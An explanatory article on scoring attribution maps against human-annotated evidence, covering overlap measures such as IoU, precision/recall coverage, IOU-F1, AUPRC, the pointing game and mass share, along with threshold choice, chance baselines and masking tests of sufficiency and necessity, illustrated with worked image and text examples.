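# Comparing attribution maps with human-annotated evidence by overlap, sufficiency and necessity

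## What is compared, and what the comparison is for

An attribution map is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning model. For a photograph the parts are usually pixels or small patches; for a text they are words. In some datasets people have also marked the evidence for the right answer, by drawing a box around an object or highlighting a phrase, and a researcher can measure how closely the map matches these marks. Another kind of test, which doesn't use the marks, is to blank out some parts of the input and run the model again to see whether its decision changes. Researchers use both procedures on image and text classifiers, and sometimes interpret the result of one as though it had come from the other.

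### One photograph and one review

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of features as input and returns a number, often a probability, for each possible label. If each pixel counts as one feature, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features.

In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) took a photograph labelled "snowmobile" from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. They ran it through ResNet50, a standard image network trained to distinguish 1,000 classes, which labelled it correctly.

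The review comes from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate beers on look, smell, taste and feel as well as overall. It describes a Californian beer called Partridge in a Pear Tree in 64 words and six sentences, and was reprinted in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012). One sentence begins "Excellent aroma of dark fruit, plum, raisin and red grape", and the reviewer gave the smell 4.5 stars out of 5. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) rescaled such ratings to run from 0 to 1, which makes this one 0.9, and trained networks to predict them from the text. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) turned the predicted rating into a decision with a cut-off, τ, by counting a predicted aroma rating of 0.85 or more as positive. The same rule, f(x) ≥ τ, works when the model's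 output f(x) is the probability of "snowmobile".

### Attribution maps

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input without the evidence, such as a black image. For the beer review, the list has 64 entries. The definition of a contribution varies between methods.

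The simplest candidate is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network and took its size, whatever the sign, as the pixel's importance. Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. If f(x) = min(x, 1) and the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

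aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the small example, the gradient is 1 over half the line and 0 over the rest, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes an attribution method for image networks that produces a map of regions instead of single pixels. It uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer, which still retains spatial information.

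Two other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of words or image patches, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The coefficient of each word or patch is its score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

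Attention weights are the proportions in which a network blends its representations of the words, and many researchers have read a high weight as a sign of importance. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) caution in *ERASER* that the weights are generally a poor guide to what drove the prediction, probably because each word's representation has already absorbed information from its neighbours.

Two sound attribution methods can divide credit for the same prediction differently without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The method underlying SHAP, which averages over the orders in which features can be added, credits each feature with half.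 Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

For the snowmobile photograph, Boggust and colleagues used LIME and kept the five patches that raised the score most. Features selected by a cutoff like this form the salient set, S. Here, the five patches highlighted a helmet.

### Annotations

The annotated set, G, consists of the features that a person marked as evidence for the correct label. Image annotations are often bounding boxes, which are rectangles around an object. ImageNet provides these for some of its photographs. Outlines follow the object's edge more closely, as in the skin lesion images that Boggust and colleagues took from a public melanoma dataset. For text, DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven datasets in which the marks range from single words to whole sentences. One of these datasets asks whether a second sentence follows from a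 first, and when it does, annotators had to highlight at least one word of the first. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses maps of where people's eyes rested on a picture. These maps give graded values, whereas a box only separates the pixels inside it from those outside.

The marks also differ in meaning. Most image annotations show where the labelled object is, but not how the annotator recognised it. Boggust and colleagues point out that someone may need only the face to recognise a dog, but may need a player or a rink to recognise a black disc as a hockey puck. The object's outline can therefore include more than the evidence or leave some of it out. Text annotators have more often marked the passages that support a label, which comes closer to recording a reason.

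The beer reviews are an exception, because McAuley and colleagues had annotators record which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses. The annotated set for aroma is therefore all 17 words of the aroma sentence, including "of" and "with". "Excellent" is presumably more informative about the 4.5 stars than "raisin" is, but the annotation treats them alike. "Dark fruit" and "plum" also appear in the sentence on flavour. A network trained to predict aroma may well respond to them there, where they would count as outside the evidence.

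Even when annotators mark reasons for a label, they may not mark all of them. If a critic calls a film dull three times, highlighting one of those phrases is enough to justify the label "negative". For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues later collected exhaustive marks for at least part of three of their datasets. Annotators also disagree with one another.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with the evidence people would give, though Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets a strict standard for images: a faithful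 map identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no other region, which no one can establish just by looking at the map.

Overlap with a human annotation measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Human labels also reflect a view of what the model should do, whereas an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes a similar point about images, where annotations mark the location of the target rather than the evidence inside the network, so a faithful map scores badly when the classifier relies on the background.

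In the snowmobile photograph, the network may have used the helmet, in which case the map is right, or the snowmobile, in which case the map is wrong. The overlap score is the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this difficulty early, because every empirical test they could think of mixed up faults of the model, faults of the attribution method and side effects of altering the input.

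*There is More to Attention* takes the opposite side and argues that plausibility should come before other criteria, because people are the ones who read the maps. That is a fair rule for choosing a display, but a risky one for finding out what a network does. If a network identifies a snowmobile by the helmet, a method tuned to agree with people would highlight the snowmobile instead and hide the network's reliance on the helmet. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it, and they think this may be the worst case of all.

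Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rely on different assumptions.

### Three questions about one prediction

The proxies that matter most here depend on masking, which means deleting features or replacing them with uninformative values so that the model no longer receives the originals. Carter and colleagues replace each masked feature with its average over the dataset, while LIME greys out image patches. A set of features is sufficient if the model keeps its decision when all other features are masked, and necessary if masking only that set changes the decision.

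A word can easily be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. The beer review contains "Excellent" and, in its last sentence, "nice". If a network predicts a good aroma whenever either word is present, each word is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the prediction stays the same when only one is removed. If the network requires both words, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

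So there are three things to ask about the snowmobile photograph:

- Does the map overlap the annotation? Hardly at all.
- Is the helmet enough for the network? The map cannot settle it. Someone has to mask everything except the helmet and run the network again.
- Does the network need the helmet? That takes another run, with only the helmet masked.

Measuring overlap requires a human annotation, but the model is no longer needed once the attribution map exists. Testing sufficiency and necessity by masking features requires running the model, without any annotation, and can be done for any set of features, including the annotated set.

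### Who asks them

One group checks models for shortcuts, meaning features that go with the right label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to use a shortcut, with 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After seeing the LIME maps, three trusted it and 25 named snow. The sample was small and the shortcut crude, but models can also learn shortcuts from ordinary data, and accuracy alone can miss them. A text classifier in the same paper reached 94% accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, partly by using words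 such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Its accuracy on web pages about the same subjects was 57.3%.

A person can read every attribution map in a set of ten, but in a set of ten thousand they have to choose which to inspect. Boggust and colleagues devised their overlap scores largely to make that choice systematic.

Researchers also use these measures to compare attribution methods, and the choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect, and attention weights scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280. They also removed the highest-scoring words, in several amounts, and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability, which was 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. Attention therefore agreed more closely with the annotators, but LIME was better at finding the words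 that affected the model's prediction. In two of the seven datasets, however, LIME led on both measures.

A domain expert can use the comparison to decide whether to trust the model at all. Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour examining a melanoma classifier with a dermatologist, using lesion outlines as the annotation. The dermatologist gained some confidence from maps that matched the lesion, and was intrigued by maps that spread onto the surrounding skin, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border. But in many images the salient set lay on distant skin or stray objects, and because of these the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." That conclusion assumes the LIME maps were faithful to the model, which the overlap scores could not show.

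### The order of work

People first annotate the evidence, preferably without having seen the maps. A threshold then turns each map's graded scores into a salient set, and overlap scores compare that set with the annotated one, for instance by the share of the annotation it covers. Sorting the predictions by overlap and by whether they were correct identifies cases to examine more closely, such as a photograph correctly labeled "snowmobile" whose map highlights a helmet and barely overlaps the annotation. Masking then tests whether the salient set is sufficient or necessary for the prediction, and the interpretation depends on the results. If the network still predicts "snowmobile" from the helmet alone, and stops predicting it when the helmet is masked, it has probably learned a shortcut. If the helmet is neither sufficient nor necessary, the next step is to question the map.

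## Scoring the overlap between map and annotation

Once a threshold has turned an attribution map into a salient set S, comparing it with the annotated set G is a matter of counting features. Boggust and colleagues use three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Ground truth coverage: GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- Saliency coverage: SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|
- Intersection over union: IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

The bars stand for the number of features in a set. G ∩ S contains the features that are in both sets, and G ∪ S those in at least one. GTC is therefore recall, the share of the annotation that the map highlights. SC is precision, the share of highlighted features that lie inside the annotation. IoU is also known as the Jaccard index.

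If the two sets share no features, all three scores are 0. In a photograph, this usually means that the map highlights only the background or some other object. A score of 1 means something different for each measure. GTC is 1 when S contains the whole annotation, so a map that highlights the entire photograph scores 1. SC is 1 when every salient feature lies inside the annotation, even if the only salient feature is a single pixel. IoU is 1 only when the two sets are identical.

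### How the scores are related

Adding |G| and |S| counts the shared features twice, so |G ∪ S| = |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|. Dividing both sides by |G ∩ S| gives

1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1, and therefore IoU = 1/(1/GTC + 1/SC − 1).

Many papers report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is F1 = 2/(1/GTC + 1/SC). Substituting 2/F1 for the sum of the two reciprocals gives 1/IoU = 2/F1 − 1, or

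IoU = F1/(2 − F1).

IoU cannot exceed the smaller of GTC and SC. Since SC is at most 1, 1/SC − 1 is at least 0, so 1/IoU is at least 1/GTC and IoU is at most GTC. Swapping GTC and SC in this argument shows that IoU is also at most SC. A salient set half the size of the annotation therefore has an IoU of at most 0.5, even if every feature in it lies inside the annotation. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object to IoU on these grounds, because a classifier may need only part of an object.

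IoU rises whenever F1 does, so the two always rank maps of the same image in the same order. But their averages over a dataset can rank methods differently. Suppose one method has an IoU of 1 on one image and 0 on another, while a second method has 0.4 on both. The first method has a higher mean IoU (0.5 versus 0.4) but a lower mean F1 (0.5 versus 0.57).

### One image of 100 cells

Suppose an image is divided into 100 cells, 20 of them annotated. Map A highlights 10 cells, 8 of them inside the annotation. Its SC is 8/10 and its GTC is 8/20. The union contains 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 cells, so the IoU is 8/22. The table compares Map A with two other maps of the same image.

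| Map | Annotated | Salient | Shared | SC | GTC | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Maps A and B have the same IoU and F1 but look very different. Map A is a small patch mostly on the object, like a map that highlights a dog's face. Map B covers most of the object and 24 cells of its surroundings, like a map that highlights a taxi and the street. Someone looking for shortcuts would want to inspect B first but couldn't tell this from IoU or F1. SC and GTC, which are computed from the same counts, distinguish the two maps.

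Map C illustrates a measure that Arras and colleagues call relevance rank accuracy. If the annotation contains K pixels, they take the K highest-scoring pixels in the map and report the share that falls inside the annotation. Because the two sets are the same size, SC, GTC and F1 are equal.

The threshold and the shape of the map both affect all of these numbers. Boggust and colleagues found that attribution methods that produce continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods that produce scattered pixels. They therefore advise comparing scores only within one method.

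### Words and spans

For text, token F1 is the same F1 computed over words or fragments of words. In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues added a measure for spans (unbroken runs of words). They thought requiring an exact match would be too harsh, so they count a highlighted span as a match if its IoU with some annotated span is above 0.5. Precision is the share of highlighted spans that match, recall is the share of annotated spans that have a match, and IOU-F1 is the F1 of the two.

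*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) counts annotated spans rather than highlighted ones, treating an annotated span as found if some highlighted span overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5. The number of matches is the same either way, as long as spans of the same kind don't overlap each other. An IoU above 0.5 means that the shared words make up more than half of each span, so no span can match two separate spans.

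Because of the cut-off, a small change in the map can move IOU-F1 from 1 to 0. The aroma sentence in the beer review has 17 words, all annotated. If a map highlights the first ten, up to "grape", token precision is 1 and recall is 10/17, so token F1 is 0.74. The span's IoU is 10/17, or 0.59, which counts as a match, so IOU-F1 is 1. If the map stops two words earlier, token F1 falls only to 0.64, but the span's IoU is 0.47 and IOU-F1 falls to 0. Even a one-word gap can have this effect. A map that highlights every word except the ninth, "red", has a token F1 of 0.97, but the gap splits it into two eight-word spans. Neither matches the sentence, so IOU-F1 is again 0. Attribution methods that score each word separately often leave such gaps.

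IOU-F1 can also be too high, because it counts every span equally, whatever its length. If a text has four annotated spans of two words and one of 40, a map that highlights exactly the four short spans has an IOU-F1 of 0.89. Its token F1 is only 0.29, because the map covers 8 of the 48 annotated words.

The name "IoU-F1" is also ambiguous. It could reasonably describe the result of applying 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) to the sets of highlighted and annotated words, but that result is token F1 and involves no span matching. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check which calculation each one used.

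### Measures that use the scores themselves

A salient set records which features passed the threshold, but not by how much. Several measures keep this information by using the scores directly.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) comes from lowering the threshold step by step and recording precision and recall each time. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, gives it as

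AUPRC = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision, or GTC and SC, at the nth threshold. For a text of five words in which the two annotated words have the highest and third-highest scores, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. Mean average precision, which some papers report instead, is this sum averaged over many inputs.

AUPRC is high when annotated features rank above the rest, and it depends only on their order. A map that gives every annotated word 0.51 and every other word 0.50 has a perfect AUPRC, although a reader would see even shading across the text. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case, from a classifier of pressure recordings from the oesophagus. One map was the difference between a recording and a synthetic healthy version of it, while another used the healthy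 version as the baseline for integrated gradients. Their AUPRCs were almost identical, at 0.33 and 0.32, but the difference map put 87% of its attribution outside the annotated region, compared with 72% for the other.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, counted a hit if that point lay on any annotated object of the right category and a miss otherwise. They calculated the hit rate for each category, then averaged over the categories. They widened each annotation by 15 pixels because some of the maps they compared were only seven pixels across before enlargement. The game suits maps that highlight one telling detail, since a map can score well without covering the whole object. It is easy when objects are large and central. Always pointing at the middle of the image scored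 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes around the objects.

The pointing game can count a map as a hit because of a single lucky peak. Suppose that, in the 100-cell image, a map gives 10 to one annotated cell, 0 to the other 19 and 0.5 to each of the 80 cells outside. This map scores a hit, although four-fifths of its attribution lies outside the annotation. *G-CAME* (2023) reports that maps from D-RISE, a method for explaining object detectors, peaked inside the correct box 86% of the time but had only 18.4% of their total attribution there.

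The usual remedy is to measure the share of attribution mass inside the annotation:

mass share = (sum of scores inside G) / (sum of all scores)

*Score-CAM* (2019) calls this the energy-based pointing game, and Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report its complement, the share outside. For the map with the lucky peak, the mass share is 10/50, or 0.2. If all salient features have the same score and all others have zero, the mass share equals SC. It also has the same weakness as SC, giving a perfect 1 to a map with all its attribution on one pixel of the object. A few extreme values can also dominate the sum, so Geiger and colleagues cap each map's scores at the 99.9th percentile.

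*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a version of the pointing game that earlier researchers had extended to all relevant points because they found the original too forgiving. The paper checks every point above a threshold and reports the proportion that are hits. This proportion is SC, calculated at a series of thresholds.

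These measures can rank models in opposite orders on real data. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hate speech classifiers on posts in which annotators had highlighted the offensive words. Two of the classifiers used the same two-stage training method, one with majority-vote annotations and the other with graded ones. The graded version scored slightly higher on token F1 (0.552 to 0.504) and much higher on IoU-F1 (0.498 to 0.141), but the majority-vote version scored much higher on AUPRC (0.745 to 0.435). A paper that reported only one measure could have presented either version as more plausible.

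### Large objects and several objects

When the annotation fills much of the image, IoU favours maps that spread widely. *SVD-Fusion CAM* tested its method on photographs in which the labelled objects covered 44% of the image on average. The map's peak fell inside the annotated box in 94.7% of the photographs, compared with 88.2% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But the method's mean IoU was only 26.1%, compared with 42.8% for Grad-CAM++, because its compact maps covered less of the large boxes. For objects smaller than a tenth of the image, it had the highest IoU of all the methods tested.

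Zhang and colleagues had seen the same reversal ten years earlier. Their contrastive maps, which remove whatever also counts as evidence against the category, beat their ordinary maps in the pointing game. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object with an IoU of at least 0.5, the contrastive maps failed on 57.0% of images and the ordinary ones on 38.7%. If the aim is to find the detail that the classifier uses, a low IoU on a large object is weak evidence against a map.

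Several objects in one image cause a different problem. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, point out that IoU is too high for a map that covers one large target and misses several small ones. Suppose an image contains one object of 40 cells and four objects of two cells each. A map that covers exactly the large object has an IoU of 40/48, or 0.83, even though it misses four of the five objects. A map that covers half of the large object and all the small ones has an IoU of only 28/48, or 0.58. The original pointing game does not fix this, because it counts a peak on any one object as a hit.

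White and colleagues therefore modified the pointing game. They divide the image into 49 squares and go through them in order of average attribution until every target has at least one hit. The score is again hits divided by hits plus misses, so if a map gives a small target little attribution, misses accumulate until the search reaches that target. A simpler option is to calculate GTC for each object separately and report how many objects the map covers at all.

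Sometimes it isn't obvious which objects belong in the annotation. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes and questions such as how many objects are to the left of the grey cube. The relevant objects could be the cube alone or the cube and everything to its left. Since the researchers saw no single correct choice, they built several annotations for each such question, from narrow to broad. A difference between two methods that appears under only one of those annotations is weak evidence that one method is better.

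### Empty sets

If nothing in the input is annotated, GTC is 0/0 and therefore undefined. SC and IoU are 0 for any map that highlights something, which would penalise every method equally, regardless of the quality of its map. Brain scans without a tumour are a typical case, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* excludes them from its overlap scores.

Leaving images out can hide errors, however. The same paper discards photographs in which the predicted class has no annotated box, which removed 99 of 1,500. If a classifier predicts "boat" for a photograph of an empty harbour, the photograph is discarded because it has no boat to annotate, even though the mistake might show that the classifier relies on water.

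SC is undefined when the salient set is empty, and the mass share is undefined when the map is all zeros. Arras and colleagues discarded the all-zero maps that Grad-CAM sometimes produced. Discarding such maps makes a method that often produces no explanation look better than it is, so papers should report the number of exclusions for each method next to its average.

### Negative attributions

Integrated gradients and LIME can both give a feature a negative score, meaning that it lowered the output. A mass share calculated from such scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Suppose one annotated cell scores 6 and four cells outside the annotation score 2, −4, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 4, so the share inside the annotation is 6/4, or 1.5.

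Different ways of removing the minus signs give different shares. Setting negative scores to zero makes the share 6/8, or 0.75. Taking absolute values makes it 6/12, or 0.5. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales every map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This doesn't affect the share when the lowest score is already zero, but in this example it reduces the share to 0.42 and gives a third of the mass to the two cells that had no effect.

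When the annotation marks evidence for the label, it makes sense to set negative scores to zero, because a feature that lowered the label's probability was not evidence for it. Plain gradients are an exception because their sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output, and Boggust and colleagues take the absolute value. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining signs and colour channels and reported the best one for each method and measure, so their figures are closer to a best case than to what a user would get with a fixed rule.

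### Which measures appear together

Papers from 2025 and 2026 rarely rely on a single overlap score. *Towards Transparent AI* lists the three ERASER measures for assessing plausibility, IOU-F1, token F1 and AUPRC, and text papers often use at least two of them. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, apply them to film reviews and biology abstracts. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) uses only one of the three, token F1, but also has people judge whether the highlighted words and image regions help them identify the label.

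Most of these papers also test the model on altered inputs. The comprehensiveness score is the fall in predicted probability when the highlighted features are removed, and the sufficiency score is the fall when only those features are kept. Deletion and insertion curves show how the output changes as pixels are removed or restored in order of their attribution scores.

| Paper | Input | Overlap with the annotation | Other tests |
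|---|---|---|---|
| Muscato and colleagues | Social media posts | IoU-F1, token F1, AUPRC | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, concentration of scores |
| *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* | Tweets with images | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, human judgements |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | Reviews, abstracts | AUPRC, token F1, a span-level score | Faithfulness to the classifier |
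| *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* | Text | Token F1, mean average precision, IOU-F1 | Modified comprehensiveness and sufficiency |
| *SVD-Fusion CAM* | Photographs, brain scans | Pointing game, mass share, IoU | Deletion, insertion, randomised weights |
| Geiger and colleagues | Medical images | AUPRC, mass share outside, squared error | Removal of pixels |

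In the *SVD-Fusion CAM* row, IoU is the only overlap score that falls when a map misses most of the object, since the pointing game and the mass share do not measure coverage. Reporting GTC and SC separately would show whether a low IoU comes from a map that is too small or from one in the wrong place, and would require no more annotation or model runs.

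## Choosing a threshold and a baseline

SC, GTC and IoU all need a salient set, but most attribution methods only provide scores, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for which features count as salient. The same map can appear to match the human annotation closely under one rule and poorly under another. Even with a fixed rule, an SC of 0.6 is hard to interpret without the SC of a baseline map that ignores the model, computed on the same images.

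### Ways to pick the salient set

The simplest rule keeps every feature whose score exceeds a cut-off, either the map's mean or one or two standard deviations above it. Boggust and colleagues used one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps because this lets the number of salient features vary from image to image.

Another rule keeps a fixed share or number of features, such as the top 10% of pixels or LIME's top five patches. The size of the set is then known in advance, but the rule keeps that many features even when the map has no clear peak. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to caption photographs. In two of them, attention was spread almost evenly over all 196 image patches. A top-10% rule would still keep about 20 patches and make such a map look selective.

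A third option is to keep as many features as the annotation contains, as relevance rank accuracy does. This removes most of the arbitrariness, but it also makes SC and GTC equal, so comparing them no longer shows whether the map was too broad or too narrow.

DeYoung and colleagues set the number of words to keep at the average length of the human highlights in each dataset, though they did this for their masking tests, not for overlap. In CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the texts average 28 words and people highlighted seven or eight of them, so each map would keep its seven or so highest-scoring words. If the annotator highlighted only three words in a question, SC could then be no higher than 3/7, or 0.43.

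The last rule starts with every word masked and restores words in order of attribution until the model reaches a set confidence. Boggust and colleagues give this confidence as 85% for the beer reviews, but the network predicts a rating, not a probability, so the figure is presumably the cut-off of 0.85 that Carter and colleagues had applied to the same networks. The restored words are sufficient for the decision by construction. If there are many of them, either the model needs many words or the map ranked the important ones too low. The rule needs extra model runs, its result depends on what replaces the masked words, and it only works for reviews whose full text reaches the cut-off.

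The table applies four of these thresholds to one map of 100 cells, 20 of them annotated. Five cells score 10, and all are annotated. Another five score 6 (four annotated), ten score 4 (six annotated) and twenty score 2 (three annotated). The remaining 60 cells score 0 and include the other two annotated cells. The mean score is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 2.6.

| Threshold | Salient | Shared | SC | GTC | IoU |
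|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Size of the annotation | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the same model and map, the choice of cut-off changes what the model appears to use. If the cut-off is the mean, the model appears to use the object and a good deal of its surroundings. If it is one standard deviation, the model appears to use about half of the object and almost nothing else.

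### What a stricter threshold does

Using a stricter threshold to make the salient set smaller can never raise GTC, because the annotation stays the same size. It usually raises SC if the highest scores lie inside the annotation. Boggust and colleagues write in an appendix that, in this case, GTC and IoU both fall as SC rises. They found this pattern in ImageNet photographs of vehicles.

IoU is less regular and can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose a stricter threshold removes a annotated features and b others from the salient set. The annotated ones stay in the union because they still belong to G, so IoU changes from I/U to (I − a)/(U − b), where I and U are the sizes of the old intersection and union. IoU rises whenever a/b is smaller than the old IoU. In the table, going from 40 salient cells to 20 removes 3 annotated cells and 17 others. The ratio is 0.18, below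 the old IoU of 0.43, so IoU rises to 0.60. Going from 20 to 10 removes 6 annotated cells and 4 others, a ratio of 1.5, so IoU falls. Even when the annotated features are exactly the highest-scoring ones, a stricter threshold raises IoU until the salient set is as small as the annotation. The steady fall in the vehicle photographs probably occurs because the boxes fill much of the picture.

In the main text of the same paper, Boggust and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of threshold. In the appendix, they say that the scores depend on the threshold and advise comparing them only under a single threshold rule. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the kinds of pattern that appear in a dataset. Under every rule they tried, they could find images whose map matched the annotation, images whose map covered only part of it, and images whose map missed it. The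 scores change from rule to rule, so a "high" score has to be defined separately for each one.

The robustness also does not extend to a single image, which can change from one pattern to another when the rule changes, as the map in the table does. Any reasonable rule is good enough for finding images to inspect. But if one model has a mean SC of 0.7 under one rule and another has 0.5 under a different rule, the gap is not evidence that the first relies more on the object.

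Boggust and colleagues advise against comparing attribution methods because continuous maps score higher. These maps score higher partly because a box or an outline is a filled area. A map that marks every second pixel of an object and nothing else has an SC of 1, but its GTC and IoU are only 0.5. Blurring the map would fill the gaps and raise GTC and IoU without revealing anything more about the model.

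### Size limits

Two sets cannot share more features than the smaller one contains. GTC is therefore at most |S|/|G| when the salient set is smaller than the annotation, and SC is at most |G|/|S| when it is larger. IoU is at most the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. If the top 10 of 100 cells are salient, the best possible scores depend heavily on the object:

| Annotated cells | Highest SC | Highest GTC | Highest IoU |
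|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When objects vary in size, the mean IoU from keeping the top-scoring tenth of pixels partly measures how many objects fill a tenth of the image. Boggust and colleagues accept fixed shares when the annotations are similar in size, as in standardised medical images. Otherwise they prefer a cut-off on the attribution score or a rule that uses the model's output.

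Cut-offs on the score also limit how many features can be selected, although this limit is easier to overlook. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any list of numbers can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. A cut-off at one standard deviation therefore selects at most half of the features, and a cut-off at two selects at most a fifth. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, GTC and IoU for the 40-cell object cannot exceed 0.5, whatever the map looks like.

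Dividing GTC by its ceiling corrects for the size of the salient set. When the salient set is smaller than the annotation, the ceiling is |S|/|G|, and the corrected score is (|G ∩ S|/|G|) ÷ (|S|/|G|) = |G ∩ S|/|S|, which is SC. When the salient set is larger than the annotation, the ceiling is 1, so the corrected score is GTC itself.

### What a random map would score

If we pick |S| of the n features at random, each has probability |G|/n of being annotated, so the expected number of shared features is |S| × |G|/n. Dividing by |S| gives an expected SC of |G|/n, the annotated share p of the input, and dividing by |G| gives an expected GTC of |S|/n, the salient share q. The expected IoU is approximately pq/(p + q − pq).

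Maps A and B in the earlier 100-cell example have the same IoU but exceed chance by different factors. For Map A, chance gives an SC of 0.20 and a GTC of 0.10, and the actual scores of 0.80 and 0.40 are four times as high. Map B's scores are only twice as high as chance. The ratio of actual score to chance score is always the same for SC and GTC, since both ratios reduce to n × |G ∩ S|/(|G| × |S|), so a report needs to include only one.

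A map that highlights everything is a second trivial baseline for IoU. Its IoU equals the annotated share of the input, which can be large. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the box around the object covered 59% of the image on average, so highlighting every pixel would give a mean IoU of 0.59.

AUPRC needs no threshold, but it still has a chance level. For a long text it is close to the annotated share. It is higher for a short text, because a single lucky word at the top of the ranking counts for a lot. With n words, g of them annotated, in random order, the expected value is

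Hₙ/n + (1 − Hₙ/n) × (g − 1)/(n − 1),

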